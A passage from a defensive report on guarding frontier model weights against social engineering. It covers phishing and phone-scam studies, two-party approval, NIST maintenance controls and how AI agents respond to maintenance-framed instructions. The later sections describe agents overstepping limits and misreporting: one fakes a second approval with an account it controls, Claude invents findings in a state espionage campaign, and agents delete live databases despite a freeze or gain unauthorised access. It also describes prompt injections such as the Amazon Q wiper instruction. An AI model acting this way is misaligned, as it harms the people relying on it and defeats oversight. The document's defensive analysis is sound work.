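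Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested an AI system that held live conversations by phone. They recruited 240 people to play employees of an invented company who had access to sensitive information. The system got sensitive information from 52 per cent of them. The rate was 77 per cent among participants who had received no warning about such calls and 33 per cent among those who had received the strongest warning. The information was fictitious and nobody's job was at risk, so Figueiredo and colleagues caution against applying the rates directly to real workplaces. The effect of the warnings is more credible than the rates themselves, because every group took part in the same role-play.

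### Phone calls from a false technician

*Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) describes a small experiment that used something very close to a maintenance pretext. Four students phoned 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, claimed that each researcher's computer had a fault, and asked them to install a program to fix it. Of the 26 people in the control group, 12 (46 per cent) complied.

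With so few participants, the true rate in similar conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 65 per cent. Even 29 per cent is far higher than the rate for any IT-themed email described above. Unlike an email, a caller can answer doubts as they arise and keep someone on the line. But the Twente callers also asked for something different, and academics are often free to install software on their own machines, so the gap does not show how much difference the phone itself made.

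Older tests found high rates too. In *User Awareness Measurement Through Social Engineering* (Mataracioglu and Ozkan, 2011), a caller posing as a new member of the IT department phoned 56 employees of six Turkish public agencies, and 38 of them, or 68 per cent, gave up a password. The share ranged from half the people called at two agencies to all eight at another. The test had no control group.

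*Towards a Security Lifecycle Model against Social Engineering Attacks* (2015) describes interviews with people who had complied with such calls. It also counts 38 of them, so it probably draws on the same tests. Some said they would have refused an outside call but trusted one that came from an internal phone. One complied without understanding the caller's technical talk. Others suspected that sharing the information might cause a problem, but they asked the caller, who had a reason to dismiss the concern.

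*A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011) describes a test in which colleagues phoned 50 bank employees and tried to get their personal online banking details. Sixteen gave both their user name and password, eight gave only their user name, and 26 refused to give anything. The callers relied on friendly conversation rather than a technical story. Both this test and the Turkish one predate much of today's security training.

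The clearest evidence against treating calls as especially dangerous comes from *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), which compared several types of social engineering. Calls succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time and phishing emails 48.3 per cent. But the paper also describes text messages as the least successful type, at 13.3 per cent, which conflicts with its lower figure for calls. Among the phishing emails, appeals to authority did worst. Tailored emails also did poorly, which the paper attributes to the scenario used. The same difficulty arose at UC San Diego Health, where the story mattered more than the general method.

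A larger phone experiment suggests that spoofed caller ID, which displays a false number or name, makes a call more convincing. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues made automated calls to 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University. They divided the numbers into ten groups of 300, varied features such as the caller's accent and the supposed organisation, and recorded who entered digits when asked for part of their Social Security number. Spoofing the caller ID had a significant effect. Tu and colleagues recommended authenticated caller ID, so that the phone network can confirm where a call comes from.

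There appears to be no public controlled experiment on how help-desk staff respond to a false request to reset someone else's login, even though such requests feature in several of the best-known breaches. The Twente researchers left out support staff to avoid disrupting their work. There also seems to be no such experiment on infrastructure engineers, employees of a frontier AI developer, or administrators asked to approve a large data transfer.

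The evidence is thinnest for requests that most closely imitate a trusted colleague, partly because employers dislike the most realistic tests. Arizona State's human resources department objected to the use of its name, so Tu and colleagues had to invent a similar-sounding office. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues cancelled a simulated message from its chief executive because it caused confusion. Francia and colleagues chose a survey partly to avoid sending real workplaces deceptive messages that named people's coworkers.

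### Training, warnings and reporting

Many employers use embedded training, which shows a short lesson to anyone who falls for a simulated phishing email. Ho and colleagues tested this at UC San Diego Health. After clicking, four groups saw different lessons and a control group saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The study also found no significant link between how recently someone had completed the compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked.

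Training appeared to work better than the average suggests against the email about a stolen password, which 3.4 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with about 1 per cent of each trained group. Training may therefore help most with messages from a supposed IT department, but one good result out of ten could be luck, and three of the four trained groups did worse than the control group on the email about a suspended account.

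At the company in the ETH Zurich experiment, training seemed to do harm. The half of the staff assigned to training took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 by the other half. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43 per cent of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have concluded that the company was catching bad emails for them. The lesson was voluntary, and Lain and colleagues did not claim that all training backfires.

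At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. Staff who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fail a later test than those who received one but did not finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but staff who finished a non-interactive lesson showed no similar benefit, which suggests that the interactive material taught them something.

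Lain and Jost (2024) concluded in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* that training works mainly as a periodic reminder that phishing exists. Employees rarely read the material, and forcing them through it did not help, because the problem was lack of attention more than lack of knowledge. Ho and colleagues report that people in that experiment who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences for future failures.

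Reminders lose their effect over time, at least for requests made by phone. In the Twente experiment, some staff received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a warning on it. Only one of the 11 people who received them a week before the call complied, compared with six of the 11 who received them two weeks before, a slightly higher rate than in the control group. These groups are tiny, and they are not fully random because the researchers moved anyone who could not remember the materials into the control group. CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's summary of this line of research, nevertheless recommends more than one round of training, but warns that repeating the same message is ineffective.

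There is some good evidence for training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which reviews earlier field experiments, describes one with 355 students, academics and staff at a university. Ten days after learning a mindfulness technique, people were less likely to fall for a simulated phishing email than those who had learned a list of rules or received no training. UC San Diego Health, where training had disappointing results, used a platform from the security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint called those results "not only unsurprising but also predictable" given research on learning, and offered advice on improving training instead of abandoning it. The company sells such training, but its argument fits the finding that most staff closed the training page within seconds.

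Supporters also argue that clicks are the wrong measure, because exercises teach people to report suspicious messages, and a single report can protect everyone. Lain and colleagues noted that companies selling reporting tools had seen users get better at reporting over time. Their own 15-month experiment gives strong evidence that reporting is valuable. Staff with a reporting button in their email program kept using it throughout. About 10 per cent of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns.

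The reports added little work for IT staff, because a program sorted them and left only about 1.5 emails a day to examine by hand. People who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more. That comparison is not entirely fair, since people who are good at spotting phishing were more likely to receive this feedback.

The evidence that reporting works does not show that training increases it. In the ETH Zurich experiment, every employee who could report had the same button, whether or not they saw training, and the company advertised it to all of them. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, so the small effect they found on clicks does not settle the supporters' argument. An employer could get much of the benefit by providing an easy way to report and thanking people who use it.

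Warnings above suspicious emails reduced dangerous actions much more than training did. Employees who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those who saw a short warning and 893 for an equally large group that saw a detailed one. The test conditions favoured warnings, because the company put them on every simulated email but not on the suspicious but legitimate ones that staff would normally see. A real filter would have to recognise a false request before it could add a warning. Ho and colleagues also suggest that employers may get more for their money from technical measures, such as hardware security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site.

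### From one employee to a whole organisation

Even if only 2 per cent of people comply, which is close to the rate for account emails at UC San Diego Health, a false request is likely to succeed when sent to enough of them. Suppose someone sends one to 50 people, each of whom has a 2 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 refuse is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one complies is about 64 per cent. With 10 targets it would be about 18 per cent, and with 200 about 98 per cent. The number of people who could grant something useful therefore matters as much as how careful each of them is.

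Sending a message to more people also raises the chance that someone will report it. Employees in the ETH Zurich experiment reported about 9.4 per cent of the simulated emails they received. If 50 people each had that chance of reporting a message, the chance of at least one report would be more than 99 per cent. The outcome would then depend on whether the security team acted on the report before someone used the stolen access. If an attacker instead calls one help-desk worker, only that worker can report the call.

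Real targets who receive the same story are not independent, however, because some stories are more persuasive than others. At UC San Diego Health, the rates ranged from under 2 to over 30 per cent depending on the story. Suppose that half of all false stories persuade 0.1 per cent of people and the other half persuade 3.9 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance that a randomly chosen story fools at least one of 50 people falls from 64 to about 46 per cent. For a story from the more persuasive half, the chance is 86 per cent, and several people may comply.

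Some people are also more likely to comply than others. If every email in the ETH Zurich experiment had carried the same independent chance of a click, about 37 per cent of the staff would have clicked at least once, but only 32 per cent did. Some of the difference arose because two-thirds of the staff saw warnings, but some people also clicked repeatedly, including one who fell for six of the eight emails. As with repeated attempts, one failed request may put other staff on their guard.

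A thief also needs much more than a click to reach model weights. UC San Diego Health counted a failure as soon as someone followed a link, before they had typed or approved anything. In the ETH Zurich experiment, 73 per cent of clicks led to a dangerous action, but even a real password may be useless without a second proof of identity. The account must then have permission to read the weights, and the transfer must get past any limits on outgoing data and, where the developer requires one, a second approver. If only a few employees have that permission, most people who click can give a thief only a starting point for reaching the weights.

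Those later barriers protect less when the request goes directly to someone with access. An administrator who believes that a migration is genuine may log in properly, pass every identity check and start the copy. The thief then doesn't need to steal a password or get anyone to click a link. The experiments did not measure how often staff comply with this kind of request.

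## Verifying requests and requiring a second approver

Stronger passwords don't stop a deceived administrator from granting a false request, because the administrator is authorised to log in. The developer also has to verify the request itself and prevent one mistaken person from granting it alone.

Two-party control requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended it for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Under that proposal, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Staff must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic compared the rule to vaults that open only when two people use two keys, and argued that even small AI companies could adopt it.

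Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described a second-approver requirement that the company had put into use. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. In its announcement of these measures, Anthropic presented two-party authorisation as a practice taken from other security-conscious organisations.

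### One request, from submission to expiry

Suppose an engineer has to move a model's weights to a new storage cluster. At a careful AI developer, the engineer would prove their identity, record a reason, link the request to a change ticket (the record of the planned work) and wait for a second person to approve it. The access would later expire, and someone would review the log.

The identity check stops someone who has only a stolen password, and a physical security key also protects against fake login pages. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. Keys that follow the WebAuthn standard use a secret specific to the site's web address, so a response given to a lookalike site won't work on the real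 one. A stricter method, which ties each response to one encrypted connection, works even if the impostor has obtained a certificate for the real site.

NIST does not count one-time codes that people type in as phishing-resistant. Nothing ties such a code to a particular login, so an impostor who receives one can use it on the real site.

Even the best security key doesn't help if someone gives an engineer a false reason to log in to the real system. NIST wants login devices to establish "authentication intent", for example by making the user press a button each time, so that malware can't use the device unnoticed. Pressing the button shows that the user meant to log in, but not that the reason they were given was true.

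Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights, and that its systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. These checks make stolen credentials much less useful to an outsider, but a deceived engineer will normally pass both by using an approved laptop from an approved location.

The recorded reason stops requests that are too vague to justify in writing. "Urgent maintenance" should not be enough. An approver can ask which model the engineer needs, where it is going and why the job requires the files. RAND researchers observed that most uses of weights do not need flexible read access to the whole set, and the same is probably true of much routine maintenance. But a maintenance pretext includes a reason, which a deceived engineer will record in good faith.

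The change ticket is harder to fake because someone other than the requester should have written it. For a storage migration, the team that owns the cluster would have opened a ticket beforehand, naming the model, the destination, the engineer and the planned time. The access system can compare these details with the request and refuse it if they don't match. This stops requests based on invented work, as in the call that Bridewell investigated, where the ticket did not exist.

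A maintenance ticket does not verify a request if the requester can open it alone, or if staff treat knowledge of a ticket as proof of identity. The FBI and CISA found that Scattered Spider members often search a victim's Slack, Teams and email for discussion of the intrusion. Attackers with that access may also learn about genuine maintenance. The approver should therefore look up the ticket in the company's system and confirm it with the owner, instead of relying on the details in the request.

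The second approval stops a false request that has fooled only one person, or a thief who controls only one account. It fails when the approver trusts the colleague too much to check the request, or believes the same story. It also fails if one party controls both accounts. ai.rud.is described a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, in which an AI agent tried to insert a harmful change into an open-source project. The agent used a second account it controlled to make the change appear approved. An approval system therefore has to establish that two different people are involved, each with their own key. The FBI and CISA found that Scattered Spider members created new identities inside victims' systems, which is a good reason to bar recently created accounts from approving requests.

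Automatic expiry stops people from using permission left over from a finished job. Anthropic also makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits how long stolen credentials are useful. But a deceived engineer can log in again, and an hour may be enough to steal the weights. Two terabytes of weights could be copied out in an hour at about 4.4 gigabits per second, so expiry works much better alongside a cap on outgoing traffic. When access expires, the system also has to end any transfer still running and cancel any tokens issued during the session.

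Prompt review of the log may catch an unfinished transfer or prevent a repeat, though the log can't stop the first theft. The reviewer checks the ticket against which files moved, how much data left and where it went. After the LastPass breach, investigators at first struggled to tell the thief's activity from an engineer's legitimate work. A ticket for each session would let reviewers check such activity against the stated task. The review achieves little if nobody has time for it or if approvers check their own decisions.

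### Lost keys and unexpected calls

A thief who can't defeat a security key may try to get the help desk to replace it. The FBI and CISA found that Scattered Spider often makes several calls, first to learn what the help desk requires for a reset and then to collect that information. Each worker hears only an ordinary question, but a help desk that records calls centrally could notice the pattern.

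In a call-back, the worker hangs up and phones the employee on a number from the company's own records. This stops a caller who has only gathered personal details. It is less reliable for mobile numbers, because Scattered Spider members have persuaded phone companies to transfer victims' numbers to SIM cards the group controls. Confirming logins over the public phone network is the only method NIST classes as "restricted", which means an organisation may use it only after accepting the risk and offering an alternative. A call to a desk phone or a video call through a company account is better, provided the original caller could not have changed the contact details or taken over that account.

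The worker shouldn't rely on recognising the employee's voice. NIST forbids voice comparison as a login method and allows other biometrics only with a physical device. Its general objection to biometrics is that they are not secret, since others can often obtain them online or without the person's consent.

NIST also describes recovery codes, secrets that users receive in advance so they can regain access to an account. A code kept in a safe is better evidence than a manager's name, but someone posing as a technician can still persuade a person to read it out.

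A developer can avoid most resets for the few people who can reach weights by registering spare keys in advance. When a reset is unavoidable, the developer could require a second approver and an in-person check, notify the account's owner through every existing channel, and block the account's access to weights for the next day. An employee who did not ask for the reset would then have time to object. Applying these rules to every forgotten password would be expensive and protect very little.

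### Changes to the code that protects the weights

Someone could also use a maintenance story to weaken a defence, for example by asking an engineer to open a network connection "for the migration". Much of the configuration for such defences is code, and in 2025 Anthropic described extra protections for repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, particular teams own the most critical parts, and every change needs a cryptographic signature.

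The author's computer signs a change by using a private key to produce a signature that others can check. The signature shows which key was used and reveals any later alteration. This stops an impostor who doesn't have an engineer's key from submitting work under that engineer's name, but the engineer can still sign a harmful change for a false reason.

Team ownership helps because people who understand the code have to agree to a change, so an attacker can't succeed just by persuading a helpful colleague in another department. The weakness is that Anthropic describes additional reviews for "some" changes, so the protection depends on which ones the company includes.

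Anthropic's February 2026 report describes another safeguard that relies much less on human judgement. Automated tests check whether new infrastructure code breaks specific security rules, such as a ban on traffic between two machines. If a supposed migration fix opens that connection, the test fails, however convincing the explanation. The tests cover only rules that someone has written down, and the developer has to protect the tests from false requests too. Anthropic also said that human review covered the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code.

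### NIST's controls for maintenance

NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that organisations can adapt to their own systems. FedRAMP, the American programme that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces the catalogue's 28 maintenance controls and enhancements in *Maintenance (MA)* and marks which ones it requires for different classes of service. Of the classes listed, Class B requires the fewest and Class D the most.

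| Control | What an organisation must do | FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled maintenance (MA-2) | Approve, monitor and record all maintenance; check afterwards that security controls still work | B, C, D |
| Tool inspection (MA-3(1)) | Inspect maintenance tools for unauthorised changes | C, D |
| Remote maintenance (MA-4) | Approve and monitor the work, require strong authentication, keep records and close connections afterwards | B, C, D |
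| Session logs (MA-4(1)) | Log chosen events and review them for unusual behaviour | None |
| Session approval (MA-4(5)) | Approve each remote session and notify chosen people of its date and time | None |
| Disconnection check (MA-4(7)) | Confirm that the connection has ended | None |
| Maintenance staff (MA-5) | Keep a list of authorised people or organisations and supervise anyone without authorisation | B, C, D |
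| Escorts (MA-5(1)) | Have qualified staff escort people without clearance; clear memory and secure storage first | D; escorts only in C |

The NIST guidance in CSF Tools' *MA-4* counts work over an organisation's internal network as remote, so an engineer in the developer's own office who connects to a cluster down the corridor is doing remote maintenance. Most software work on frontier models would therefore fall under these rules.

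Under the same guidance, strong authentication must use more than one factor and resist replay, so that nobody can record a login and reuse it later. A password plus a typed one-time code could meet both conditions, but such codes don't count as phishing-resistant under NIST's 2025 identity guidelines. A developer protecting weights should therefore go beyond the maintenance control's minimum.

FedRAMP's listed classes omit several of the controls most useful against a maintenance pretext. Without the session-approval enhancement, which requires approval for each session, an organisation could arguably approve a supplier's remote work once and let many sessions follow. Notification may be even more valuable, because it brings in people the requester did not choose. A storage team notified of a migration it never planned can object before the copying starts.

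For outside technicians, the list of authorised personnel stops a stranger who merely claims to work for a supplier. It fails if former staff are still on it, or if the person at the door checks only the company's name. Escorts need technical knowledge as well as permission to supervise, since someone who cannot follow the commands on the screen can do little more than watch. NIST's strictest escort rule also requires the organisation to clear the machine's memory and remove or disconnect its storage before work begins. A server running a frontier model holds weights in memory, so it would have to go out of service first.

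Inspecting tools addresses a problem from the Salesforce thefts, where employees approved altered versions of a familiar program. Checking the security controls after maintenance should catch a firewall rule that someone relaxed for the work and forgot to restore.

Anthropic lists SP 800-53 among the standards its security programme incorporates. This alone is little evidence of how strict the company is, because organisations using the catalogue decide for themselves details such as who approves a session and which events to log.

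### How much a second approver helps

The benefit of a second approver depends on how often both people make the same mistake. The chance that both accept a false request is the chance that the first accepts it, multiplied by the chance that the second accepts it given that the first did.

Suppose two approvers each wrongly accept 5 per cent of false requests. If their decisions are independent, both accept 0.25 per cent of false requests (0.05 × 0.05), a twentieth of the rate with one approver. But if the second accepts half of the false requests that the first accepted, both accept 2.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.5), which is only half the rate with one approver.

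| Approval rule | One false request succeeds | At least one of 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 64% |
| Two approvers, decisions independent | 0.25% | 5% |
| Two approvers, second accepts half of what the first accepts | 2.5% | 40% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published the real rates for access to weights. The last column assumes that the 20 attempts are independent and that no refusal raises an alarm.

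Approvers who never speak to each other can still make correlated mistakes, because both hear the same story. Suppose one false story in ten is convincing enough that 41 per cent of approvers accept it, while 1 per cent accept each of the others. The average is still 5 per cent, but two people deciding separately would both accept 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01², or about 1.7 per cent of false requests. That is almost seven times the 0.25 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. A third approver would lower the rate only to about 0.7 per cent. Results varied widely between stories in the UC San Diego Health experiment, which suggests that this kind of dependence is realistic.

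A developer should give the second approver a different source of information to make the approvals more independent. If both approvers read the same explanation, the second mainly checks whether it sounds plausible. A well-written story makes little difference if the second approver instead asks the cluster's owner whether a migration is planned. It also helps if the second approver belongs to another team, decides before seeing anyone else's approval, and can refuse without annoying their own manager. However, someone from another team may know too little about storage to recognise an odd request, which is another reason to ask the cluster's owner.

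The system should also choose the approver. If a requester can try three people in turn, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Recording a refusal and showing it to everyone who handles the request afterwards removes most of the advantage of asking several people.

The calculation assumes that two honest people assess the request. In Anthropic's description, one employee makes the request and another approves it. Both have a chance to spot the fraud if an outsider has deceived the requester. But if a thief is using the requester's account, only the approver can catch it, and the failure rate goes back to 5 per cent. Requiring two approvers besides the requester would restore the second judgement, but it would also interrupt staff more often.

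### Approval fatigue

Approvers may stop looking closely if almost every request they see is legitimate. An approver who handles 20 requests a week and sees one false request in five years could approve everything and be right about 99.98 per cent of the time, so their record would look excellent until they approved the false one.

The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 report, though it concerns AI agents' commands and not access to weights. The company's coding agent usually needs the user's approval to run a command that the user has not already allowed. Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because users become less careful when the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users also automatically approved code changes and simple commands.

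In a second example, the FBI and CISA describe Scattered Spider members sending repeated multifactor authentication requests until an employee pressed "Accept". The problem is partly different, because the employee may be trying to stop an annoyance, whereas a reviewer of routine requests has grown used to them. In both cases, approving a request takes less effort than investigating it.

None of this provides a failure rate for two-party control. Requests to read frontier weights should be much rarer than coding commands, and an approver who sees one a month may take it seriously. For public safety reasons, Anthropic redacted part of its description of the second approval, so outsiders can't judge how demanding that approval is.

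A developer could measure the problem by occasionally sending its own approvers harmless fake requests, as employers already do with phishing emails. It could also reduce the number of requests by automating routine work that doesn't require a person to see the weights. Adding warnings to the approval screen would probably help less, because approvers can get used to them too.

### Emergency access

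Strict approval rules can make an outage worse. A model may fail while the usual approver is asleep, or a fault may lock out the approval system itself. NIST's maintenance controls include obtaining support or spare parts within a set time after a failure. In its discussion of outside technicians, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, NIST acknowledges that suppliers may need privileged access with little or no notice, and suggests temporary credentials that work once or for a very short time.

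Emergency access is risky because an attacker can easily present a false request as an emergency. Suppose 0.25 per cent of false requests pass the normal route and 5 per cent pass the emergency route, which has one approver. An attacker who can choose the emergency route faces the weaker check every time, even if staff use that route only once a year. The "break glass" access that worried RAND's researchers has the same weakness. In 2025 Anthropic said it was still working to resolve and reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. These are to be expected in a large system, but they mean that the normal procedure was not the only route.

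A developer can limit the danger by separating permission to restore a service from permission to copy its weights. During an outage, engineers may need to restart machines, undo a software change or switch customers to another cluster, but none of these tasks should require sending weights outside the protected environment. An emergency export would make sense only if every protected copy were at risk, which should be extremely rare if backups are properly secured.

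A second approver for the remaining emergency access can be on call, as engineers are. If nobody is available to approve a request, opening emergency access could immediately alert several people, grant narrow permissions for a short time and trigger a review the next day. The alert matters because a single deceived engineer may not realise that anything is wrong.

### The cost of delay

An hour's wait before a weight transfer would also help prevent theft. It would give the system's owner time to see a notification and other staff time to report a suspicious message, as many did within half an hour in the ETH Zurich experiment. A caller who insists that the work can't wait an hour would also give the approver a reason to check the request more closely.

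But waiting costs money. If engineers made 40 requests a week and each took 30 minutes to clear, they would wait 20 hours a week in total, and expensive chips might sit idle. A slow process can also weaken security by encouraging people to ask for more access than they need, hold it for longer or keep a copy somewhere less protected. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that security can interfere with productivity. It said in 2025 that its code-review measures improved protection "without significantly reducing engineering velocity", though this is the company's own assessment.

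The best compromise is probably to reserve long waits for a few rare actions, such as exporting weights, replacing a key or adding someone to the list of approvers. A planned migration takes days or weeks to prepare, so an extra hour makes little difference. Delaying an urgent security patch leaves a known flaw open, but installing the patch should not normally require exporting the weights.

### Using AI to review changes

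AI could take over some of the checking that people find tedious. In 2025 Anthropic said it used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to re-check minor updates to changes it had already approved. By February 2026 a Claude model was also looking for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. This is a promising defence against maintenance pretexts, because a supposed backup fix that also opens a new outside connection would show such a mismatch.

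An AI reviewer can read every line of every change without losing concentration. There is also some evidence, from a related task, that Claude can spot suspicious behaviour. When Anthropic tested a Claude model that supervises coding agents, the model caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks and 98 per cent of 46 examples from outside researchers. These results may not carry over to code review, or to an attacker who keeps adjusting a request until it passes.

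People still have to deal with what the AI flags. The supervisor raised about 10,000 alerts a week, other Claude models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic's test did not cover the filter that removes common false alarms, so the filter could discard a real attack even if it was among the 91 per cent that the supervisor catches.

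As with human review, mistakes in AI review can be linked. If one Claude model writes a change and another reviews it, both may miss the same problems. The reviewer also has to read text from the requester, which could contain a prompt injection. It can often see that a change opens a network connection, but without access to tickets and the people who own the system, it can't tell whether anyone planned the claimed migration. A human who sees that the AI found no problems may also check the change less carefully.

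Small updates to approved changes deserve particular caution because human reviewers expect the least trouble from them. AI review is safest when it can block a change or send it to a person but cannot replace the second human approver for access to weights.

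## How AI agents respond to instructions presented as maintenance

A false request can get a bad change past an AI reviewer. An AI agent that carries out maintenance can do more damage, because it can copy, move or delete the files itself.

### Why an agent can mistake text for authority

An agent combines a model with a surrounding program, often called a wrapper. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) explains that the wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. To use a tool, the model replies with a specially structured message naming it. The wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model, without notifying the user. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Some tools can run any command that the user could run.

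Suppose an engineer asks an agent to work through the night's maintenance tickets. The developer's standing instructions, the engineer's request and the tickets all reach the model as one stream of text. If someone has added an unauthorised instruction to a ticket, the model may treat it as part of the job. Developers train models to give more weight to trusted sources, but this creates only a tendency to do so. Rescorla notes that nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, even ones very similar to its training examples, and that the same input can produce different results.

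Maintenance makes the problem harder because tickets are supposed to contain instructions. An agent that ignored every instruction in a document would be safer, but it couldn't do the engineer's work.

An agent also can't verify a claimed role from the text alone, because an attacker can write the same message the infrastructure team would. A more capable model might notice more inconsistencies, but it still can't tell a genuine message from an identical fake without outside evidence, such as a verified login or confirmation from the system's owner.

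The agent may also have more access than the person making the request. A contractor who can't open the weight files might still write a ticket for an agent that can. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf.

A user can lie to an agent directly, or someone else can plant an instruction in material that an honest user asks the agent to read, which researchers often call indirect prompt injection. An agent can also cause damage during genuine maintenance without anyone deceiving it. Checking the user's identity may stop an impostor, but it doesn't prevent planted instructions or the agent's own mistakes.

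The main public incidents include examples of all three problems.

| Incident | Was there an attacker? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude Code, 2025 | Yes, a state-sponsored group | The group broke into a handful of about 30 targets |
| Amazon Q coding extension, July 2025 | Yes | A deletion instruction reached users but did not run |
| Replit, July 2025 | No | An agent deleted a live database, which the user later recovered |
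| PocketOS, April 2026 | No | An agent deleted a live database and its backups |
| Anthropic security evaluations, disclosed from July 2026 | No | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents |
| Anthropic computing cluster, disclosed August 2026 | No | An agent deleted a large number of jobs |

None of the public accounts describes a theft of model weights.

### Attackers who claimed to be security testers

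In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators said they were doing defensive testing for legitimate cybersecurity firms. Companies pay testers to attack their systems, so the same action can be lawful or criminal depending on whether the owner has agreed to it.

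The false story worked long enough to launch the campaign. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including collecting credentials and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and made the final decisions about what to take. Individual tasks looked like routine technical requests, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. This suggests that a developer can't rely on judging each request separately.

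Anthropic spent ten days investigating the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and improved its detection systems. Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, which made the operators' work less reliable. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work.

This is strong evidence that a false professional identity can help people misuse a model trained to avoid harm. It does not show how often this works, because Anthropic's account does not include the number of similar requests Claude refused.

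The case also differs from weight theft in that the operators used Claude to attack other organisations' networks. Their story helped them avoid a refusal but gave them no access to anything inside Anthropic. Someone who deceived an agent working on a developer's own cluster might also gain the use of its permissions, but they would first need a way to reach the agent.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported in September that the campaign's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also listed prompt injection of deployed AI systems among the methods that opportunistic criminals use, but gave no success rate. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period covered. Those models have extra safeguards, so this doesn't show that they are better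 at recognising a false story.

### A clean-up instruction in an official update

Amazon Q is an AI assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that programmers can add to their code editor as an extension. In July 2025, an attacker inserted an instruction into the extension that would have made the assistant delete users' files and cloud resources. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) noted that the instruction described the deletion as "cleaning" a system, which makes this the closest known case of a maintenance pretext aimed at an AI agent.

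SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) dated the attacker's first submission to the public code repository to 13 July and the affected release to 17 July. In *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS traced the breach to an access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and an automated process included it in the release. Users only had to install an official update to receive the code, without opening a suspicious document or answering a false request.

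SC Media reported that the extension had more than 964,000 installations, but this figure doesn't show how many people received the altered version. AWS found that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. The attacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning about AWS's security. Either way, the assistant never acted on the instruction, so the incident can't show whether it would have obeyed.

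AWS first described an attempted change to the code, but later confirmed in a bulletin that the malicious code had shipped with the extension. The company replaced the token, removed the code and released a new version. A token with narrower permissions could have prevented the attack, and a second person reviewing the release might have caught it.

Planted instructions can also reach a coding agent through the files it reads. In October 2025, AWS responded in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) to a security blog that had demonstrated this in two AWS coding tools. A user had to have a chat open and direct the tool to a malicious file, but the tool could then run some commands without asking for confirmation. The need for a user to direct the tool to the file is only a modest obstacle, because a programmer investigating a fault may have to open unfamiliar files.

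In its August 2026 risk report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, Anthropic argues that successful large-scale prompt injection is probably difficult outside tests. It points out that criminals already have a strong financial reason to hijack other people's agents and run their own work for free, yet no significant operation of that kind has come to light. This is reasonable evidence against widespread hijacking but weaker evidence about weight theft, because a thief might need only one success against one valuable target.

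### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a test by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. By SaaStr's account, he had repeated the instruction many times, including 11 warnings in capital letters.

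The freeze was a written instruction, and nothing in the system enforced it. SaaStr found that development and live work shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent therefore had direct access to business records while it worked on unfinished software. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development and live databases automatically, improve the recovery tools and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not make changes.

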